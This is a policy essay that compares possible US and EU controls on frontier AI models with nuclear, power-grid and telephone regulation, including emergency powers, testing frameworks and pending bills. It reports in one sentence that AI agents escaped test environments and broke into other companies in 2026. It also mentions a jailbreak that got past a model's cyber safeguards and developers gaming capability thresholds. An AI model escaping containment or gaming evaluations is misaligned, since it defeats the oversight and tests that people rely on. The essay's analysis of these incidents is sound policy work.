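Nuclear regulation starts by controlling a material that is hard to make and can be counted. Enriching uranium requires specialised plants, where inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the nuclear field has "inherent physical barriers" that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack.

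A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and an inspector would find nothing missing. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government may already be stealing American weights. Section 108 lets the government take back nuclear material, but there is no equivalent way to take back a model once someone has copied it.

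Advanced chips resemble uranium more closely than AI models do, because few companies can make them and a frontier model needs many of them. An AI agency based on the IAEA would probably have to count chips and data centres instead of models. That could show where somebody was training a very large model, but it would be much less useful for finding out who was running a stolen one.

### Slow reactors and fast models

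The NRC took nearly four years to license two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and the first began commercial operation in 2023, eleven years after licensing. Many people in the industry blame such delays partly on the regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. At the 2026 pace, a leading AI company would release about eleven frontier models in that time.

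Risk ratings can also change within a year. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* points out that OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, as a low risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but rated o1, released that December, as a medium risk.

Some legislators have adapted to this speed. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under nuclear law, by contrast, a reactor stays off until its application is approved, even if the review runs late. The nuclear default is safer if reviewers are competent and merely slow. For AI, it would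 also let an understaffed agency block a model without finding anything wrong with it.

### Grams and benchmarks

The hazard scale is the most appealing part of the November framework and the hardest to copy. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 900 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in the middle category and 8.4 grams put it in the lowest. The department later raised the lower figure to 38.6 grams after revising its assumptions about radiation doses. Experts had to use judgment to set these thresholds, but they had an undisputed unit of measurement.

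AI has one measure that is nearly as simple, the amount of computation used in training. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But this measure is a poor guide to what a particular release will do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have had the same total, despite their different safeguards.

Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring the hazard, but experts disagree about how to run and interpret them. In its comments on OpenAI's policy paper, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan relies on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist" and will take years to build. If that is right, six months is far too short for the framework's hazard levels. The dispute about the Fable jailbreak also arose from disagreement over how to judge a test result.

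*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A court could easily apply those thresholds after a disaster, but officials acting before one would still need the disputed tests to predict what the model might do.

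De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, suggests a partial remedy based on export controls for encryption. The government published the key lengths that brought a product under those controls but kept its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model. Developers would then know what would trigger a review, even if they disagreed with the result.

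### Few developers and many users

The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, and there are even fewer frontier AI developers. The comparison favours regulating AI in this respect, because an agency could put a team inside every leading company.

Nuclear power and AI differ in what customers can do with the product. A power station's customers can't use its electricity to melt down the reactor, but an AI model may help one customer repair a network and another break into it. In Semafor's *View* column, Reed Albergotti sees little prospect of certifying a model as "safe" when every industry uses the technology and safety testing relies on learning from past mistakes. Examiners at the developer can check its safeguards and security, but they can't foresee everything that millions of customers will try.

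### The tools worth borrowing

Resident examiners are the best candidate for borrowing from nuclear regulation, since they can work without an agreed hazard scale and while the technology is changing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants government examiners to check developers against binding federal standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Who employs them matters because an evaluator who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, whereas an NRC inspector works for the government and eventually moves to another plant.

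Peach Bottom also shows that examiners can miss problems even when they work on site. The NRC already had resident inspectors at the plant, but it was a tip that led to the shutdown. A dangerous decision at an AI company might consist of one engineer changing a setting, so examiners there would need staff who felt safe talking to them.

The NRC's procedure for urgent orders would also work for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes separate Senate talks about letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Under the NRC's rule, the regulator must also state its evidence at the start, and there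 is a quick way to contest it. In June, a neutral official hearing such a challenge could have asked whether Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same demonstration as the jailbroken Fable. Officials could have kept Fable offline in the meantime.

Shutdown conditions written into a licence might be even more useful, because the developer and regulator would agree on them before release instead of arguing once a problem appeared. They could agree, for example, that if testers got past a model's cyber safeguards in more than a set share of attempts, the developer would restrict the model to vetted customers until it had fixed the problem. They would have to revise the threshold often, and attackers might find a route that the tests had missed. But customers could read the condition in advance and keep a second model ready, which Fable's users had no chance to do.

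## The comparison with electricity and telecommunications regulation

If people depend on frontier AI, the law on electricity and telephones is a closer model for it than nuclear law, which is based on the danger of a running reactor. Electricity and telephone law is based on what happens to customers when the service stops. Governments have also used it to force companies out of the market.

### The utility bargain

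A town rarely has two sets of power lines, because the second would cost about as much as the first and the two would have to share the same customers. The owner of the only set could overcharge people or refuse to connect them. To prevent this, American states gave each utility an exclusive territory and let it charge rates that covered its reasonable costs plus a profit. In return, the utility accepted what lawyers call the duty to serve, which meant it had to serve everyone in the territory who paid, on fair terms, and could not abandon them without permission.

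The idea that businesses people depend on have special duties to the public is older than electricity. English judges required innkeepers to take in any traveller who could pay, since someone turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses, which western farmers could hardly avoid using. Telephone companies later became "common carriers", which must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers.

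In return for these duties, an electricity company gets a territory where no competitor can take its profitable customers. AI developers have no such protection.

### Reliability standards and planned blackouts

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American utilities followed reliability standards voluntarily until 2005, when Congress made the standards compulsory by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. A private non-profit body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards cover matters such as trimming trees near power lines and training control-room staff. Neither body can use section 215 to order anyone to build a power station, so a grid can meet the standards and still run short of electricity.

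When electricity supply falls short of demand, operators deliberately cut off some customers to prevent an uncontrolled collapse. Britain has planned the order in advance in its Electricity Supply Emergency Code, which puts most customers in lettered blocks that lose power in turn, for three hours at a time. Protected sites, such as certain hospitals, stay connected. The U.S. Code's *§ 824a* directs federal regulators to make utilities report expected shortages, file contingency plans and share out any shortage without undue prejudice to particular customers.

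A priority list works only if the information behind it is good. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators cut demand by up to 20,000 megawatts, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. Many gas facilities were missing from the utilities' lists of critical customers. Some lost electricity and sent less gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse.

An AI developer would find such a list even harder to write, because it often can't tell which hospitals or water companies use applications built on its model. Officials wrote a crude priority list after the cut-off, in the annex to Lutnick's second letter in June 2026, which named the organisations that could have Mythos 5 back first.

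### Section 202(c) and the Campbell coal plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order a company to generate or deliver electricity during a war or a power emergency. The secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this authority as broad enough to order nearly any temporary change in how the country's grid and power stations run. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days at most, but the secretary can renew it repeatedly.

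Most orders used to be brief responses to storms, floods or extreme temperatures. One on the Department of Energy's 2026 list still fits that pattern. According to DOE (2026), the grid operator PJM asked on 17 May for permission to use backup generators at data centres and other large sites. The next day it received an order that lasted until 20 May.

The department has also used section 202(c) to stop power plants from retiring. Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025. The state's regulator and MISO, which runs the regional grid, had approved the closure after finding that new sources would more than replace the plant's output. On 23 May the department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days, citing possible shortages that summer.

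Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups went to court in July 2025, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on 11 September 2026. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) limits section 202(c) to cases where a risk of substantial harm needs immediate action by the federal department rather than the states. The department had shown only that a shortage was possible. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains that an emergency could still involve a future event, such as a deteriorating nuclear plant failing in three years, if someone had to act now and the state would not.

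The department's own regulations supported the same conclusion. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) notes that they define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity. But Consumers Energy had announced the closure in 2021.

The plant still stayed open, because the judges had ruled only on the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and the department was by then on its sixth. The department asked the court on 26 October to rehear the case (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*) and issued a seventh order on 13 November. Michigan was still opposing the rehearing on 18 November (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). The latest order runs until 12 February 2027, by which time the series of 90-day orders will have lasted more than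 20 months.

FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) approved a new rule for sharing out the cost of keeping Campbell available. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* put that cost at $259 million, which Consumers Energy wants to recover from customers in Michigan and ten other states. By mid-November the company had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). Owners sometimes oppose such orders even when they may recover the money. Tri-State and Platte River, two part-owners of Craig Station, a coal plant in Colorado, challenged the order covering it in their *Petition for Review* (2026).

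If Congress gave officials a similar power over AI, they could order a developer to keep an old model running for hospitals that had not yet moved to a new one. The Campbell case suggests that Congress would need to define the emergency narrowly. It would also need to require more than a new signature to renew an order, because an order may expire before a court rules on it.

### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

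Congress set tighter limits in section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which it added in 2015. The section covers a "grid security emergency", in which a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack is seriously damaging the reliability of important parts of the grid, or is about to. The energy secretary can order emergency measures only after the president identifies the emergency in writing, and the president must promptly explain that decision to Congress.

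Under the U.S. Code's *§ 824o–1*, each order expires within 15 days, and the secretary can reissue it only if the president makes a new written finding. The secretary must consult industry bodies and the Canadian and Mexican governments where time allows. A company that breaks certain other rules by obeying an order is legally protected unless it was grossly negligent. Companies can also recover substantial costs of obeying an order if they could not reasonably recover them through their normal prices.

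An order's purpose must also be to protect or restore the reliability of the grid, even if that means switching something off. For example, an operator might have to disconnect an infected control system so that the rest of the grid keeps working. An order against a frontier model may have no such purpose, because officials may simply want the model off.

A 15-day limit would have changed the Fable case a little. The controls lasted 18 days, so the order would have needed one renewal, around 27 June. President Trump would have had to sign a statement that the emergency was continuing. He might well have done so, but officials would have had to prepare a justification while the negotiations continued.

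### Permission to end a telephone service

Section 214 of the Communications Act bars a carrier from ending, reducing or impairing service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that this will harm neither the "present nor future public convenience and necessity". The FCC can also approve a temporary or emergency stoppage. If a carrier cuts service without permission, a court can block the cut.

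A telecommunications carrier that wants to discontinue a service must notify its customers and apply to the FCC. It must also notify the state governor and the defense secretary, since a line that few people use might still serve a military base. Customers can object, for instance because no other company serves their area. For many years the FCC treated an unopposed application as granted after 31 days if the carrier lacked market power, and after 60 days if it was dominant. In 2025 the FCC proposed loosening these rules.

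In 1994, the FCC exempted mobile carriers from section 214's exit rules, relying largely on competition to protect their customers.

In 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission also adopted a test for carriers replacing traditional telephone service with newer technology. To get quick approval, a carrier had to show that the replacement performed about as well, met standards for services such as emergency calls, and worked with important equipment that customers already had. A service with clearer calls might still fail the test if it did not work with a customer's medical alarm. Similarly, a new AI model could score higher on general tests but break a system that a hospital built around the old one.

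### How the FCC removed China Telecom Americas

The FCC can also revoke a carrier's permission to operate. China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, sold international connections to businesses and mobile service to customers including Chinese travellers and students. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies asked the FCC to revoke the company's section 214 authorisations on national security grounds. Later that month the FCC ordered the company to explain why the commission should not begin revocation proceedings.

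China Telecom Americas replied in June. The FCC found the reply inadequate, opened a formal proceeding in December and invited more written evidence. The company asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge, where it could have tested the government's case more fully, but the FCC refused.

On 26 October 2021 the commissioners voted unanimously to revoke the authorisations. They found that the Chinese government could influence and control the company and might force it to hand over, disrupt or misroute American communications. They also found that the company had broken two of the five commitments in a 2007 agreement with the US government and had not been fully candid with officials. In their view, a new agreement would not work because they could not trust the company. The FCC also had classified evidence, but said the public record alone was enough to justify its decision.

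The FCC gave the company 60 days from the order's publication on 2 November to stop the affected services, and promised the company's mobile customers a guide in English and Chinese to their options. The D.C. Circuit declined to pause the order and upheld it in December 2022, finding that written proceedings had given the company a fair chance to respond. The company had lost that business almost a year earlier, so even a ruling against the FCC's reasoning was unlikely to save the service.

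The order covered only services that needed a section 214 authorisation, so the company could keep selling some others, including data centre space. Regulators would face the same difficulty with AI. If an order named a chat service, for example, the developer might still offer the same model to businesses through another product.

Officials gave China Telecom, a company controlled by a foreign government, about 18 months of proceedings and then two months to wind down. They were later far less patient with Anthropic. Part of the difference is reasonable. China Telecom's ownership was a lasting problem, and another 60 days added little to a risk that had existed for years, but 60 days would be far too long if a jailbreak really did give anyone a working cyber weapon. However, Lutnick's suspicion that Chinese intelligence might use Anthropic's models resembled the suspicion about China Telecom.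 For that kind of risk, officials could probably have given Anthropic a few days to present its evidence.

### The President's power and the "internet kill switch"

Section 606 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, gives the president much broader powers over communications. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations or let a government department run them. In December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt set up a system for using this power.

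The power over wired networks applies in fewer circumstances. It requires a proclaimed war or threat of war and ends no later than six months after the war or threat is over. While it lasts, the president can close any "facility or station for wire communication" or hand it to a government department. The government must pay the owner just compensation. An owner who thinks the offer is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more.

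Legislators wrote those words before the internet existed. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and require the owners of designated critical infrastructure to take emergency measures. A declaration would have lasted 30 days and been renewable, though a committee amendment would have required Congress's approval after 120 days.

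Critics called this an "internet kill switch". Civil liberties groups objected that the bill's emergency measures were so vague that the government might interfere with lawful speech. Lieberman added to these concerns when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability. The sponsors replied that section 606 already gave the president wider powers and that their bill would limit emergency action to the most critical systems.

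In late January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all the country's internet during mass protests and kept it off for about five days. The next month, the senators introduced a new version of their bill, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, under which no federal official would have authority to shut down the internet. It did not pass either. The critics had stopped a new power, but section 606 remained unchanged, without the 30-day limits or the explicit ban on a shutdown.

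It is unclear how section 606 would apply to a frontier model. The definition of wire communication includes services incidental to sending messages, and a hosted model sends its answers over cables, but its data centre is mainly used for computing. The president would therefore have a stronger case for closing the connection to a data centre than for ordering the developer to withdraw a model.

### The powers side by side

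The table adds an urgent nuclear shutdown order and the June letter to Anthropic for comparison.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Notice | Duration | Review | Duty to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | Energy secretary | War or power emergency | None required | 90 days if environmental law conflicts; renewable | Request to the department, then appeals court | Yes, if ordered to supply power |
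| Section 215A | President, then energy secretary | Attack on the grid or solar storm | None required | 15 days; president must approve each renewal | Request to the department, then appeals court | As ordered, to protect reliability |
| Section 214, carrier leaving | FCC | Carrier's application | To customers, governor and defense secretary | Until the FCC decides | Appeals court | Yes, until the FCC agrees |
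| Section 214, China Telecom Americas | FCC | Security risk and lack of trust | About 18 months of proceedings | Permanent | Appeals court, which upheld it | None after a 60-day wind-down |
| Section 606, wired networks | President | Proclaimed war or threat of war | None required | Up to six months after it ends | Suit over compensation | None |
| Urgent nuclear order | NRC | Serious violation or hazard | Reasons given with the order | Until the NRC allows a restart | Quick challenge, hearing, then court | None under the order |
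| June 2026 letter | Commerce secretary | Claimed security risk | None | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice | Suit dropped without a ruling | None |

Lutnick's letter was as quick as the emergency powers in electricity law, but unlike them it had no time limit and no provision for cost. Revoking a licence is also open-ended, but the licence holder first gets a chance to answer the evidence, which Anthropic did not have.

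### Which duties fit frontier AI

A general duty to serve would suit frontier AI badly. An electricity company doesn't need to know what a customer plans to do with the power, whereas Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos 5. If Anthropic had to accept every paying customer, it would lose one of its main safeguards. A narrower duty could protect existing customers who have passed the developer's checks, while still letting the developer suspend any who misuse the model.

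AI customers also have more choice than most households have in electricity. If Google withdrew one of its models, a bank could move much of its work to OpenAI. The 1994 decision on mobile carriers suggests that regulators should not require providers to get permission before withdrawing a service if customers can switch. Regulators might keep the requirement for tasks that only one model can do, such as the hardest cyber defence work, but other models usually soon match it.

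AI models are also replaced much faster than power plants, which makes it harder to regulate their retirement in the same way. A coal plant takes years to plan and may run for half a century. Leading AI companies were releasing new frontier models about every seven weeks in 2026, and they retire old ones partly to free processors for the new. If a developer had to apply to a regulator before every retirement, it might still be answering objections about one model when that model's successor was already out of date. Advance notice and a period when both models are available would give customers most of the protection of an approval requirement with much less paperwork.

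Regulators would also have to define what the developer must supply. An inspector can check whether a utility has delivered the required kilowatt-hours, but a developer could keep a model's name while giving customers slower or worse answers. Regulators could require a fixed version of the model and limit response times, but they would have trouble defining an acceptable answer for every use.

Section 214's ban on impairing service without permission would be dangerous if Congress copied it directly for AI. Fable 5 came back in July with a new safeguard that blocked more harmless programming requests than before, which a customer could fairly call an impairment. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have needed permission to fix the jailbreak that had alarmed the government. Any duty to keep AI services running therefore needs an exception for safety fixes, and a company that uses it should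 have to explain the fix promptly afterwards so that it can't use the exception to cut costs.

Several smaller utility duties would suit AI developers better. A developer could file a contingency plan for losing a data centre or a model, warn customers when it expects a shortage of computing power, and ask business customers to register critical uses so that it knows whose service to restore first. None of this requires a monopoly or a standard product. Customers such as hospitals and water companies would have to do some of the work, because they often know more than the developer about how they depend on its models.

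### Whether utility duties would protect incumbents

Utility law has a history of protecting the companies it regulates. In 1963 a small company later known as MCI asked the FCC for permission to offer private microwave links between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, and other carriers opposed the plan. The FCC did not approve it until 1969, so the incumbents avoided this competition for six years.

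Frontier AI developers could gain in the same way if the government required a licence to offer an important service. Even without a licence requirement, a duty to keep models available for years would favour the largest firms. Google could reserve processors for an ageing model with few users, but a young company might need those processors for its next model. The young company might also avoid selling to hospitals rather than promise them several years of service.

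Forcing companies to keep a service running could also discourage replacements. The D.C. Circuit warned that keeping a retiring power plant open distorts the price signals that lead companies to invest in new capacity. If the government made a developer keep a popular model available at a low fixed price, rivals would have less reason to build an alternative, and the model's customers would then depend even more on the old supplier.

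Telephone law also helps new entrants. Since 1996 Congress has required local telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switch providers, where technically feasible. The closest equivalent in AI would be a duty to let customers take their stored data, instructions and test results to another supplier in a usable form. This would make switching easier and cost a small developer little, although a prompt tuned for Claude may work poorly on Gemini.

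The threshold for heavier duties should depend on how many essential services rely on a model and how quickly they could replace it. A rule based only on the developer's size would miss a small company whose model ran in every ambulance control room, and it would burden a large one whose customers could quickly switch to another model. Someone would also have to pay for the spare capacity. Consumers Energy can ask regulators to spread the cost of the Campbell plant across eleven states, but a developer in a competitive market might lose customers if it raised its prices to cover an unwanted model. Governments will therefore probably have to pay if they want such a model kept running for the public's benefit.

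## Government control before a model is released

Utility law protects customers who already rely on a service. Nobody relies on an unreleased model, so a government that wants control before release is usually worried about what the model could do. Its options range from asking developers to notify it to banning release without its permission. The United States has mostly chosen weak, voluntary options.

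### Four strengths of release control

| Control | What the developer hands over | Who decides on release | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A notice or report describing the model and its risks | The developer | Officials can ask questions or look for some other power to use |
| Government testing | Access to the model before release | The developer | Officials report the problem, and the developer chooses whether to fix it |
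| Staged access | The model itself, to a small group of chosen users | The developer, the government or both | The model stays with that group until someone fixes the problem |
| Licence | Evidence that the model is safe enough | The government | Release is illegal |

A government can make notification, testing or staged access either voluntary or compulsory, and that choice matters as much as the type of control. A developer in a hurry can skip a voluntary test. A compulsory test with a deadline, as in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, is much milder than a licence because the ban on release expires automatically at the deadline.

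Most American law on frontier models requires only notification. California requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model's risks when they release it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that measures close to existing industry practice became law while the most demanding bills stalled. China comes closest to requiring a general licence. A company there must pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, but the assessment focuses more on forbidden content than on hacking or weapons.

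### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

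The agencies also had to design, with developers, a voluntary framework that combines government testing with staged access. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose them. Ordinary customers may wait longer, since these partners get access first.

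An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry. He said companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

Section 3(c) of the order seems to address that fear by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But officials can still require a licence under some other law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law to require a licence for foreigners' access to Fable 5. Kessler made the voluntary process even less voluntary in July, when he warned companies that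 his bureau had tools to use if they ignored it.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In a coalition letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and others asked the president to publish the framework. CBS News reported that month that it was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

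Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, since a company could know who decides, how long they have to decide and how to contest the result without learning anything about the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper also finds no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that the standards institute NIST publish such criteria, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. That dependence is a weakness because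 the NSA also breaks into foreign networks and has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page, voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team to check that those controls work. They also promised an external auditor and oversight by their boards.

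The accord is weaker than even compulsory notification, because the companies answer to their own auditors and directors. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares it with the pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. The main addition is outside experts who will work inside the companies and can raise the alarm.

The companies and officials met on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. None of these milestones would require a company to delay a release if its auditor found something alarming.

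### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make some duties binding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

Larger developers would have more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or when deploying it. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, which a new under secretary of commerce would license.

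That organisation would judge whether, given the developer's safeguards, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill requires licences for the inspectors but not for the models, and an ordinary release would need only notification.

Section 8 adds an emergency power that covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could stop a model before release. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge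 the order in court.

Federal officials would not be able to use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage them from stretching older laws, but it might not have stopped Lutnick, who instead cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also cause disputes. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic could not have used that exclusion by showing that Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.7 gave the same answer as Fable. For a cyber weapon, however, the main definition covers only help "that is not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that any help available from Haiku was publicly available. A judge would have had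 to decide between those readings. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November but that it is unclear what form any AI legislation will take. Some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

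### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has binding power to take a model off its market. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval before release.

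The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then ask the developer under Article 93 to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

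The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the developer offers binding. The developer has a right to be heard and normally gets at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. A developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

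Article 93 allows the Commission to request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is harsher. The general EU rule that measures must be proportionate will probably fill that gap. The Act as a whole combines compulsory notification with testing on demand and a power to remove the model afterwards.

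### The case for binding control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to argue that governments should require only transparency, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have made the risks clear. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, independent testers would check large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let its evaluator block a release.

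The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A regulator must approve an aircraft before it flies, but under most of Anthropic's options a developer could release a model unless the agency had found something wrong. The framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, but not to pass an evaluation before each release. An agency that found a violation could seek fines or a ban on the developer's next models, but it could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

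Experience with voluntary safeguards supports Amodei's call for binding rules. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounts, their early-warning systems failed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies. Most of these incidents were discovered only afterward. A developer that delays a model also loses sales to rivals who don't, so voluntary restraint is least dependable when those losses would be largest.

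Binding rules could also protect developers. In June, a statute that defined the danger, set a deadline and required a hearing would have constrained officials more than export law did.

### The case against it

Binding control before release depends on how good the tests are. Fable 5's testers missed the jailbreak that Amazon reported within days of the launch, and another month with the same testers might have found nothing more. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist", and Amodei warns that if the requirements are fixed, those that matter little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Congress might also need years to revise a fixed list, while a company can revise its own in a week.

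The unreliability of tests is a much better argument against licensing models than against testing them. A test that misses half the dangerous models still catches the rest, but a licence based on that test also delays harmless models and gives the public too much confidence in those that pass.

Delay can hurt the people who repair software. Executive Order 14409 lets the government have a model for 30 days before trusted partners can use it to fix flaws. AISI put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If open-weight developers kept to their own timetable, a 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up. Officials could avoid most of this loss by testing the model while a few defenders were already using it.

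Critics also accuse Amodei of trying to regulate his competitors out of the market. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his plan to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. Anthropic's thresholds weaken that comparison, because they exempt any developer that earns at most $500 million a year from AI and spends at most $1 billion on research.

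The accusation is stronger in the case of large developers of open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so a regulator would have a sound reason to review them more strictly. But stricter review would also help Anthropic, which sells hosted models.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block a model for its hacking ability might also forbid other activities, such as fully automating AI research. Some people would welcome that, but a president could use the same power to favour a friendly company, and secret test results would make the favouritism hard to prove.

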